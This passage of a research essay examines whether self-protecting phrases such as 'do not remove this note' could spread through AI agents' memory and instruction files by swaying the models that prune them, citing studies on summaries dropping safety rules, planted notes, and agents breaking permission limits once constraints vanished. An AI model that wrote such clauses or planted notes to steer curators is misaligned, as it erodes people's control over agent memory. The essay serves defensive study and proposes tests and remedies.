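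A clause's drawbacks probably have less influence than this in real instruction files, because developers can rarely tell whether a single line helps. Chakrabarti also looked at the messages that developers attached to 1,018 wholesale rewrites. Developers mentioned that the file had grown too long in five per cent of these messages, and never mentioned that it had stopped working.

### Do models leave such clauses alone?

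The model's main assumption is that curators delete notes with the clause less often. To test this on a language model, someone would have to give it the same rules with and without the clause. Nobody seems to have done this, but several experiments from 2026 show how language models treat other wording in and around a rule.

The closest evidence is a pruning test by Chakrabarti, in which Claude Sonnet 5 pruned the instruction files of 11 real projects. Given only the instructions, it deleted 6.0 per cent of a file. It deleted 17.1 per cent when each instruction had a comment explaining why it existed, what had happened since, and what a maintainer should do next. A different model had written the comments after reading each project's history.

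So text attached to a rule can nearly triple how much a model deletes. The comments mixed evidence with advice, and we can't tell which the model was acting on. They also mostly made deletion easier, which is the opposite of a retention clause's effect.

A more artificial experiment by Chakrabarti suggests that even irrelevant comments can affect deletion. Models had to work out the hidden requirements of a writing task by adding and deleting instructions over 15 rounds. Without comments, the list of instructions ended up 56 per cent longer than necessary. With comments from earlier rounds, the excess was 13 per cent. With comments from unrelated tasks, there was no excess, but the responses met fewer of the requirements. In that case, the models apparently deleted instructions more readily without identifying which ones were unnecessary.

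In a related test without comments, stronger models ended with longer lists. The final list was 1.7 times the length of the reference list with Claude Haiku 4.5 as curator, 3.1 times with Sonnet 5 and 6.7 times with Opus 5.

Kwon (2026) tested wording more strictly in *Explicit, Not Longer*, though the wording expressed doubt and did not ask anyone to keep the note. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim and the other with it in a separate labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then had to compress eight notes into either 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3 per cent of trials with the label and 14.4 per cent with the brackets. Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1 per cent with the label and 40.8 per cent with the brackets.

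Haiku also dropped the whole claim less often when the note had labels, in 55 per cent of trials compared with 63 per cent without them. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing that a note's wording can protect it from a model. But Sonnet dropped claims about equally often with and without labels, and making the bracketed doubt longer did not help with either model. The sample of claims also mattered, since an earlier version with only ten claims found no clear effect on these models.

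### Rules that disappear in summaries

Strict wording does not seem to protect an instruction much when a model summarises. If a session becomes too long for the context window, the program usually has the model write a summary, and the agent continues from that. Engineers call this compaction. Unlike in a review of stored notes, the model is mainly trying to get on with its task, but in both cases a model decides which instructions last.

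In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) checked whether 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions were included in the next summary. Summaries left out only 6.2 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone and 35.9 per cent of those about how to work, which is the category that "Never skip this" belongs to.

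Salle and colleagues also ran agents on a programming test with three rules against cheating. The summary prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, yet the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out nearly two. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries can't restore it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

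*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports even larger losses from running Claude Code's compaction prompt on 20 real agent configurations. After one round, 53 per cent of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10 per cent. If every round had preserved 53 per cent of the remaining rules, only about 4 per cent would have survived all five. Perhaps some rules were more likely to survive than others, as selection requires. But the later rounds may have had less text to cut, and nothing shows that wording affected which rules survived.

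These figures are for whole rules, and a clause inside a rule could do better or worse. If a clause survived copying 53 per cent of the time, its fitness in the model would be 1.003, so it would lose almost all of its advantage. The clause would do even worse if a model rewrote the entire pool at each review, because the original note would then be at risk as well as the copies.

The length limit on summaries matters as well. In Chen (2026), *Governance Decay*, the share of summaries that preserved a rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent as the limit shrank from 300 words to 15. The rule's place in the session also mattered. Compaction led to no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the program kept, but raised the violation rate by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry.

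Chen also found that text addressed to the summarising model can change what that model keeps. When a rule was marked as not overridable, the rate at which agents let a later message override it fell from 17 to 10 per cent, but with 60 trials in each condition the difference could easily be chance. These trials also tested whether agents obey a rule, not whether a curator would keep it, and a curator might delete a rule that it would have obeyed.

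AI models therefore respond to the text around a rule, but there is no good evidence that they keep a rule because it includes a request to keep it. The 5 and 10 per cent figures in the model are still guesses.

### What curators' own instructions tell them

A model that prunes memory also has a prompt describing what to keep. Several published prompts give the model little reason to obey a retention clause. In *MemRefine* (2026), the model compares two similar memories and must judge them by their factual information, "not by surface wording". If they differ only in wording, it should normally delete one. The prompt for the LightMem system, reproduced in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), requires the model to delete an old memory that directly conflicts with a newer one, with no exception for memories marked as permanent.

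The nightly prompt in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) has a less clear effect. It tells the model to keep the gist and adds that "Exact wording can go", which should gradually change or remove any fixed phrase. But it also favours whatever was emotional, surprising or repeated, which might help preserve a note that warns of disaster or a warning that agents have copied into several notes. *MemRefine*, by contrast, counts emotional filler without facts as low-value content.

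These prompts are mainly for facts about users and events. A rule such as "run the tests one at a time" doesn't become redundant the way two records of one holiday do. Models also left out constraints that their prompts explicitly told them to keep, so we can't assume they would follow these prompts consistently.

### Why a retention clause could still spread

An evolving pool needs variation, and models can easily produce new retention clauses, such as "do not remove this rule", without any special instruction. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), an agent that had scored 0 out of 10 on a piece of writing saved guidelines for next time, including the line "CRITICAL LEARNING: If this rubric exists in memory, the user WANTS this style."

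The argument is circular because it treats the note's presence in memory as evidence that the user wants it there. A curator who accepted this reasoning would always have a reason to keep the note. Nobody tested whether the line had that effect. The same system let agents correct their notes after new feedback, and one agent replaced "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy".

Curators are also unusually likely to heed a clause about deletion. A curator has to read a note before judging it, so it will read the clause too, and a model may be more compliant than most people who received chain letters. Deleting a necessary rule can cause an obvious failure, while keeping a useless one rarely causes a failure that anyone notices.

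A clause could also spread because it is attached to a useful rule, even if it has no effect on curators. In experiments that scored texts on how well they spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues bred texts that got agents to save and repeat them. It is harder to say whether anything similar can happen when nobody scores texts for their spread.

### Programs that copied themselves without a score

This can happen among simple computer programs. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters. The programming language had ten commands, two of which copied a character from one place to another. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated them again. A program could overwrite its partner or itself,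 so both could change.

The researchers set no task and gave no scores, but self-copying programs took over in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations. Because a memory full of copies compresses well, the researchers detected takeovers with file compression, which Bennett and colleagues had earlier used on chain letters.

The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly through interactions between programs. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, corrected this in *BFF*. They built a test that recognises a self-copying program as soon as it appears. In the original set-up, they tested about 5 million programs before finding one. When they instead generated random programs in which about half the characters were commands, they tested about 450,000. Interaction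 was necessary only for the program to spread.

A retention clause is much easier to produce than a self-copying program, since a model can write one in a few words. The comparison is weaker as a guide to whether the clause spreads. A self-copying program writes itself over its partner, whatever the partner contains, whereas a clause can't copy anything and affects deletion only if a curator responds to it. The programs also had no users who wanted them to do something else.

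Even among programs, the result depended on the language. In a language with a single, awkward command, the shortest self-copying program the researchers could write was 60 characters long, or 25 in a variant. No self-copying program arose by itself in billions of executions, but when the researchers put one in by hand, it often took over quickly. The experiment shows that selection for copying doesn't need a score, but it gives no estimate of how likely such selection is among agents' notes.

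### Why most pools are poor places for it

Some pools select instructions by their results, so wording has little independent effect. In the others, the main obstacles to self-protecting clauses are rewriting, deliberate editing and a lack of time.

Instruction files in software projects go through only a few versions. Chakrabarti's growth data cover 19,267 changes to about 1,800 files, or about eleven per file. If each change counted as a review in the model with exact copying, eleven reviews would raise the clause's share from 5 to about 8 per cent, far short of half. And Zarzycki found that projects seldom share paragraphs, so these files are closer to the pool that only stores notes, where the share never passes 9.5 per cent.

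Deliberate editing can eliminate the advantage. When developers rewrite a file wholesale, they typically remove about 50 instructions and add about a dozen. A line that ends with "never remove this" disappears with the rest unless somebody deliberately keeps it. Useful rules are more likely to return, because the problems they solved recur. Chakrabarti found that 60 per cent of the instructions developers restored to a file had been removed in a rewrite. A clause that solves no problem would return only if its author was in the habit of writing it.

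Automatic curators could remove the shortage of time, since an agent that reviews its memory every night completes 60 reviews in two months. But the kind of nightly review in *Can an LLM dream?* rewrites the notes, and frequent paraphrasing weakens a clause. Self-protecting clauses would do best in a pool where models often decide which notes to delete or share, while ordinary software copies the surviving notes word for word.

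### Other reasons for a protective clause

Finding many retention clauses in a pool would not show that selection had favoured them, because agents may have written them deliberately. An agent might expect a later model to delete an important rule by mistake, and add a clause to protect it. Selection could still act afterwards if curators kept the note with the clause and deleted similar notes without one.

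Agents may also add retention clauses out of habit, since language models learn from human documents, and people have filled manuals and computer code with warnings not to remove things. If agents put a retention clause on 9.5 per cent of their new notes and curators ignored it, the clause would be on 9.5 per cent of the pool. That is the same share as in the model where agents put it on 5 per cent of new notes and curators deleted those notes half as often. Only a comparison of new notes with old ones would distinguish the two cases.

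Some warnings deserve to stay. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes agents that had the opportunity, and some pressure, to exceed their permissions. None did so when the constraints were still in their context, either in full or in a faithful summary. When the summary omitted the constraints, the agents broke them in 87 per cent of cases. Chen similarly found no violations in the 90 trials where the summary kept a rule, and violations in 38 per cent of the 315 where it did not.

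A curator who keeps such a rule because of an emphatic warning has made the right decision, and the author may have written the warning because they knew what would happen without the rule. But the wording stays the same when the facts change. A curator who read only the note about database tests would have had the same reason to keep it after each test got its own database.

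## How could this be tested, and what would prevent it?

The hypothesis is that curators keep notes with a retention clause, so the clause becomes more common in the pool. An experiment could test the first part fairly quickly, but testing the second requires the history of a real pool. The four tests below cover both.

### Following rules through a project's history

Version histories can show whether rules with a retention clause last longer than others. A researcher would start at a file's first version and follow every rule forward until somebody deletes it or the history ends. Starting from today's rules would miss those already deleted, a problem that also affected the study of chain letters.

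Chakrabarti's program already does most of this. It looks for each rule in the next version of the file, first by exact wording and then by similarity, and counts a rule with no match as deleted. In a check against 50 hand-labelled version changes, all of its matches were correct, and it found 93 per cent of the true matches. But it splits text into sentences, so it would count "Do not remove this rule" as a separate rule. The researcher would have to link such sentences to the rules they protect, and record whether a later edit removes the rule or only the sentence protecting it.

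Two readers who don't know how long any rule lasted then mark the retention clauses. The researcher pairs each marked rule with an unmarked one of similar length and subject, added to the same section in the same edit. The researcher drops a pair if somebody rewrites the whole file, because nobody has then judged the rules one by one. Voria and colleagues plan to retrieve the other files that each edit changed, which could help show whether a rule still applied. The compression measure from the chain-letter studies could help find reworded copies of a rule in other projects.

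The result is the deletion rate with the clause divided by the rate without it. If the clause halves the deletion rate, as in the retention model, the ratio is 0.5. By a standard formula for survival studies, about 65 deletions across both groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a ratio of 0.9 with the same probability would take about 2,800 deletions.

This comparison rules out inertia as an explanation, because both rules in a pair have had the same time to be forgotten. A ratio close to 1 would count against the hypothesis, but a low ratio would support it only weakly, because people may add "never remove this" mainly to rules that matter.

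### Taking the rules out

If rules with a retention clause last because they are useful, agents should do worse without them. A researcher could test this by giving an agent the same tasks with the full file, with one rule missing, and with the rule present but its clause removed. The last version is necessary because a clause like "never skip this" might make agents follow a rule more reliably even if the clause has no effect on curators.

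Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that replays tasks from a developer's earlier sessions with and without one item from the current files. It runs each task three times each way, alternating between the two. It also records whether the item entered the agent's context, and never deletes an item that the agent did not use.

Such tests are noisy. When Giampieri measured the same files twice, the success rates differed by 3.3 percentage points. The tool reached the expected verdict on six of eight items, but on only two of the four that Giampieri had planted with a known answer. It kept one useless guide that the agent never opened, because two tasks happened to go worse without it. Distinguishing an 80 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 290 independent attempts in each condition.

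A harmful rule can be easier to spot. In *SkillCycle* (2026), an agent that had to find two objects and put them somewhere succeeded 15 times without a certain rule and 9 times with it, partly because the rule led it to pick up objects it had just delivered. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of rules that cut the average length of generated code from 1,041 characters to 454, and reports what happened when whole categories of rules were removed. Without the four sections about process and budget, the code became 5 characters shorter, so those sections contributed nothing to the reduction. They may have helped in other ways, since code length doesn't measure quality.

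It is normal for some rules to be useless. When Chakrabarti removed 300 benchmark instructions one at a time, 17.3 per cent of the removals made no difference because the model met the requirement anyway. The test therefore has to compare rules that have a clause with equally old rules that don't. It should also remove rules in groups, since two rules can produce the same behaviour, and removing only one of them would then change nothing.

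This test checks whether rules with a clause last because they help. If removing them does more damage than removing other rules, usefulness could explain why they last, which would count against the hypothesis. If removing them makes no difference, they may still matter. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the correct fact in front of them in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30. Giampieri warns that a rule for a rare situation looks useless until that situation arises.

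### Adding the clause at random

An experiment can remove the author's choice of which notes carry the sentence "Do not remove this note." The researcher collects ordinary notes, some current and some obsolete, and randomly chooses which ones get that sentence. The others get a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "This note is about the test suite," because irrelevant comments also changed how much models deleted in Chakrabarti's experiment.

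Each note goes into a separate copy of a realistic pool, so that the notes don't compete with each other. The curator then gets its usual instructions, and the researcher counts the deletions. The number of notes needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the deletion rates with and without the clause. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 notes per group. The curator would then delete about 22 notes in one group and 43 in the other. Detecting a difference between 9 and 10 per cent would take about 13,500 notes per group.

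Because the clause is assigned by lot, its author's opinion of the rule cannot explain a difference in deletion rates. An equal or higher deletion rate among notes with the clause would count against the hypothesis. If the curator deleted 10 per cent of both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, enough to rule out the clause halving the deletion rate but not lowering it from 10 to 8 per cent. The obsolete notes matter most, since keeping a useful rule does no harm.

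*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) provides a precedent for this kind of experiment. It describes a controlled study of whether agents follow the instructions in such files, looking at four structural features of the files. The study did not test whether curators keep the instructions.

### Comparing with a pool pruned at random

The clause's share of a pool can also rise by chance, or because models add it when they rewrite notes. According to *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017), researchers who study cultural change often use a neutral model, in which nobody prefers one variant to another, as a baseline. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, a paper about simulated ecosystems, describes running such a baseline, called a "neutral shadow model", alongside the original system. The shadow model is as similar to the original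 as possible, but without selection.

A shadow pool would start as a copy of the real one and receive the same new notes. Whenever the curator deletes notes, a program deletes the same number from the shadow pool, choosing at random among notes of the same ages. Models copy and rewrite the shadow notes as often as they do the real ones. The researcher runs perhaps a thousand shadow pools and records the share of notes containing the clause after every review.

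Suppose the real pool has 200 notes, 40 of which contain the clause, and the curator deletes 20 notes, only one of which contains it. Random deletion would remove four notes with the clause on average, but about 6 times in 100 it would remove one or none. A single review would therefore prove little, and the researcher would need to follow the pool through many reviews.

If the real share stays within the range that covers 95 per cent of the shadow pools, chance and rewriting are enough to explain it, which would count against the hypothesis. A share above that range would mean that curators were favouring notes with the clause, though perhaps because of some other feature of those notes. Only the experiment with random clauses can show whether the clause itself was the reason.

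### Expiry dates

Nobody seems to have tested a remedy specifically against retention clauses. Researchers have measured how expiry, recorded reasons and deletion based on results affect agents' memory in general. The evidence for hiding a note's remarks about itself, or for giving each note an owner, is only indirect.

Any of these remedies could also delete something vital. Suppose agents help to run a vaccine warehouse, and their pool contains this note: "Never restart the alarm server on backup power, because the freezer alarms stay off afterwards. Do not delete this note." The note should stay, even though it has a retention clause and the warehouse has a power cut only about once every two years.

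With a default expiry date, a program deletes each note after a set time unless somebody renews it. The program doesn't read the note, so any instruction in it to keep the note has no direct effect. GitHub's Copilot Memory, for example, deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may restart when the agent checks and uses an entry. GitHub (2026) reports a test in which developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 per cent when it did not. The test covered the whole memory system, so the effect of expiry alone is unknown.

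When memories fade, agents also lose facts that are still true and have to learn them again. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, reduced this problem by making some types of memory fade faster than others. Their system scored 2.66 points higher on one test than Mem0, another memory program. Without the different rates of fading, its result on another measure fell to less than a fifth of what it had been. But the system automatically estimates how fast each memory should fade, so a note containing a word such as "permanent" might be kept longer.

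Deleting a note may not delete the text derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a deleted fact can survive in a summary that a model wrote earlier. Removing duplicates would help with copies inside one pool. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), removing duplicates was the main step in a clean-up that shrank one memory store by 58 per cent, with 97.2 per cent precision in what it kept.

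At the warehouse, a 28-day limit would probably delete the warning long before the next power cut. The company could instead keep the warning when it expires and review it at the next power-cut drill.

### A reason and evidence for each rule

If a rule includes its reason, a curator can check whether the reason still holds instead of relying on "never skip this". In a 51-round version of Chakrabarti's experiment, adding comments cut the final list of instructions from 211 per cent longer than the reference list to 1 per cent longer, while the responses met the same share of the hidden requirements.

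The comments had a fixed form that stated the failure that led to the rule, a guess at its cause, and what would show the guess to be wrong. When models wrote free-form comments, almost all of the reduction disappeared. In two other tests, comments roughly doubled the tokens the maintaining model used per round.

An agent can write a convincing but false reason, so the curator also needs evidence it can check. GitHub stores facts about a project with references to the code that supports them, and tells agents to check that code before using a fact. When GitHub planted false facts that cited irrelevant or missing code, the agents consistently found and corrected them.

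Recording where a note came from can help too. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted notes influenced the agent about 80 per cent of the time when the system rated notes only by their apparent usefulness. That fell to zero when the system also considered their origin, and rose to 30 per cent when the origins were forged. Checking origins wouldn't stop a retention clause written by one of the company's own agents, because its recorded origin would be genuine.

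The evidence for the warehouse warning might be an incident report in a ticket system that the company has since closed. A curator that finds a dead link could delete the warning as unsupported. The company could save a copy of the report with the warning and, if a link is dead, test the restart on spare equipment. Chakrabarti expects that automatically deleting rules based on their recorded reasons will remove some whose reasons were real, and advises keeping a person involved and exempting safety rules.

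### Deletion by use and results

Deleting notes based on their results gives their wording little influence over which ones are kept, but Xiong and colleagues found that it needs a reliable judge. It also takes many attempts. Giampieri's method needs six per task for each rule, so testing the 39 rules of a typical file on ten tasks would take 2,340 attempts.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, limit the work by checking at most four skills at a time, chosen from those used most. They remove a skill only after it has been used enough and has scored low several times in a row, which protects rarely used skills. A strict size limit can undo this protection. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a limit forces out the lowest-ranked skills even when there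 is little evidence about them.

A skill can also appear useless because the model fails with or without it. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a published rule that retires a skill if it makes almost no difference to the score. The rule removed 57.5 per cent of the skills for tasks that the model failed either way. They suggest retiring a skill only if the model does well without it. When they judged skills on one task and checked those judgements on another, their rule removed 14 per cent of such skills, compared with the published rule's 45 per cent.

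Two years of ordinary work at the warehouse would show no benefit from the warning. A simulated power cut would better test whether the agent leaves the alarm server alone without it. Until somebody has run that simulation, the warning should stay. The *Trackable Skill Library* system can recreate a retired skill after new failures, but here the first failure could spoil the vaccines.

### Hiding a note's remarks about itself

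A program could remove sentences such as "Do not delete this note" from the copy that the curator reads, and leave the stored note unchanged. This addresses the suspected cause most directly, but there is little evidence on how well it would work. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives one reason to try it. When a system used a note's content to decide how far to trust it, planted text that sounded confident got high trust. But a whole note can sound confident, so removing one sentence may not be enough.

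In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had a model rewrite stored records to remove signs of bias. By Liu's measure, this removed about 90 per cent of the effect of a bias towards long answers and about half the effect of a bias towards citing authorities. The result for authority bias comes from a single run, and in 15 later runs that bias had no effect to remove.

Hiding remarks adds a step to every review, and the filter can make mistakes. It might treat "because the freezer alarms stay off afterwards" as part of the plea, since it warns of bad consequences. The curator would then see only an unexplained rule about restarting a server. A safer filter would hide requests to keep or delete a note but never statements about what will happen. A second reader should also see the full note before a deletion becomes final.

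### A named owner

A named owner is a person who must approve deleting a rule and answer questions about it. Someone who remembers why a rule exists has less need to judge it by its wording. The nearest evidence is Chakrabarti's finding that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people deleted them. Within the same section and edit, people deleted their own instructions 1.16 times as often as neighbouring ones. This is a correlation, and Chakrabarti did not study formal owners.

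The main drawback is the time that reviews take. An owner who spends five minutes on each of 39 rules every three months needs more than three hours per review. The engineer who wrote the warehouse warning might also leave, and a successor who has never seen a power cut there might approve its deletion along with fifty others. The company could assign the warning to a job role instead of a person, include it in every handover, and require a second signature for safety rules. If an owner doesn't reply, the rule should stay until somebody else reviews it.

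Alongside any of these remedies, the company could exempt a few vital rules from automatic clean-up. In a similar test by Chen, the program put the rules back word for word after each summary, which used about 47 tokens, and agents no longer broke them.

But a self-protecting clause would also be safest on a list of exempt rules. Agents should therefore be able to propose entries but not add them, and the list should be short enough for people to test every rule on it. At the warehouse, people would restart a spare alarm server on backup power once a year and check whether the freezer alarms come back on.
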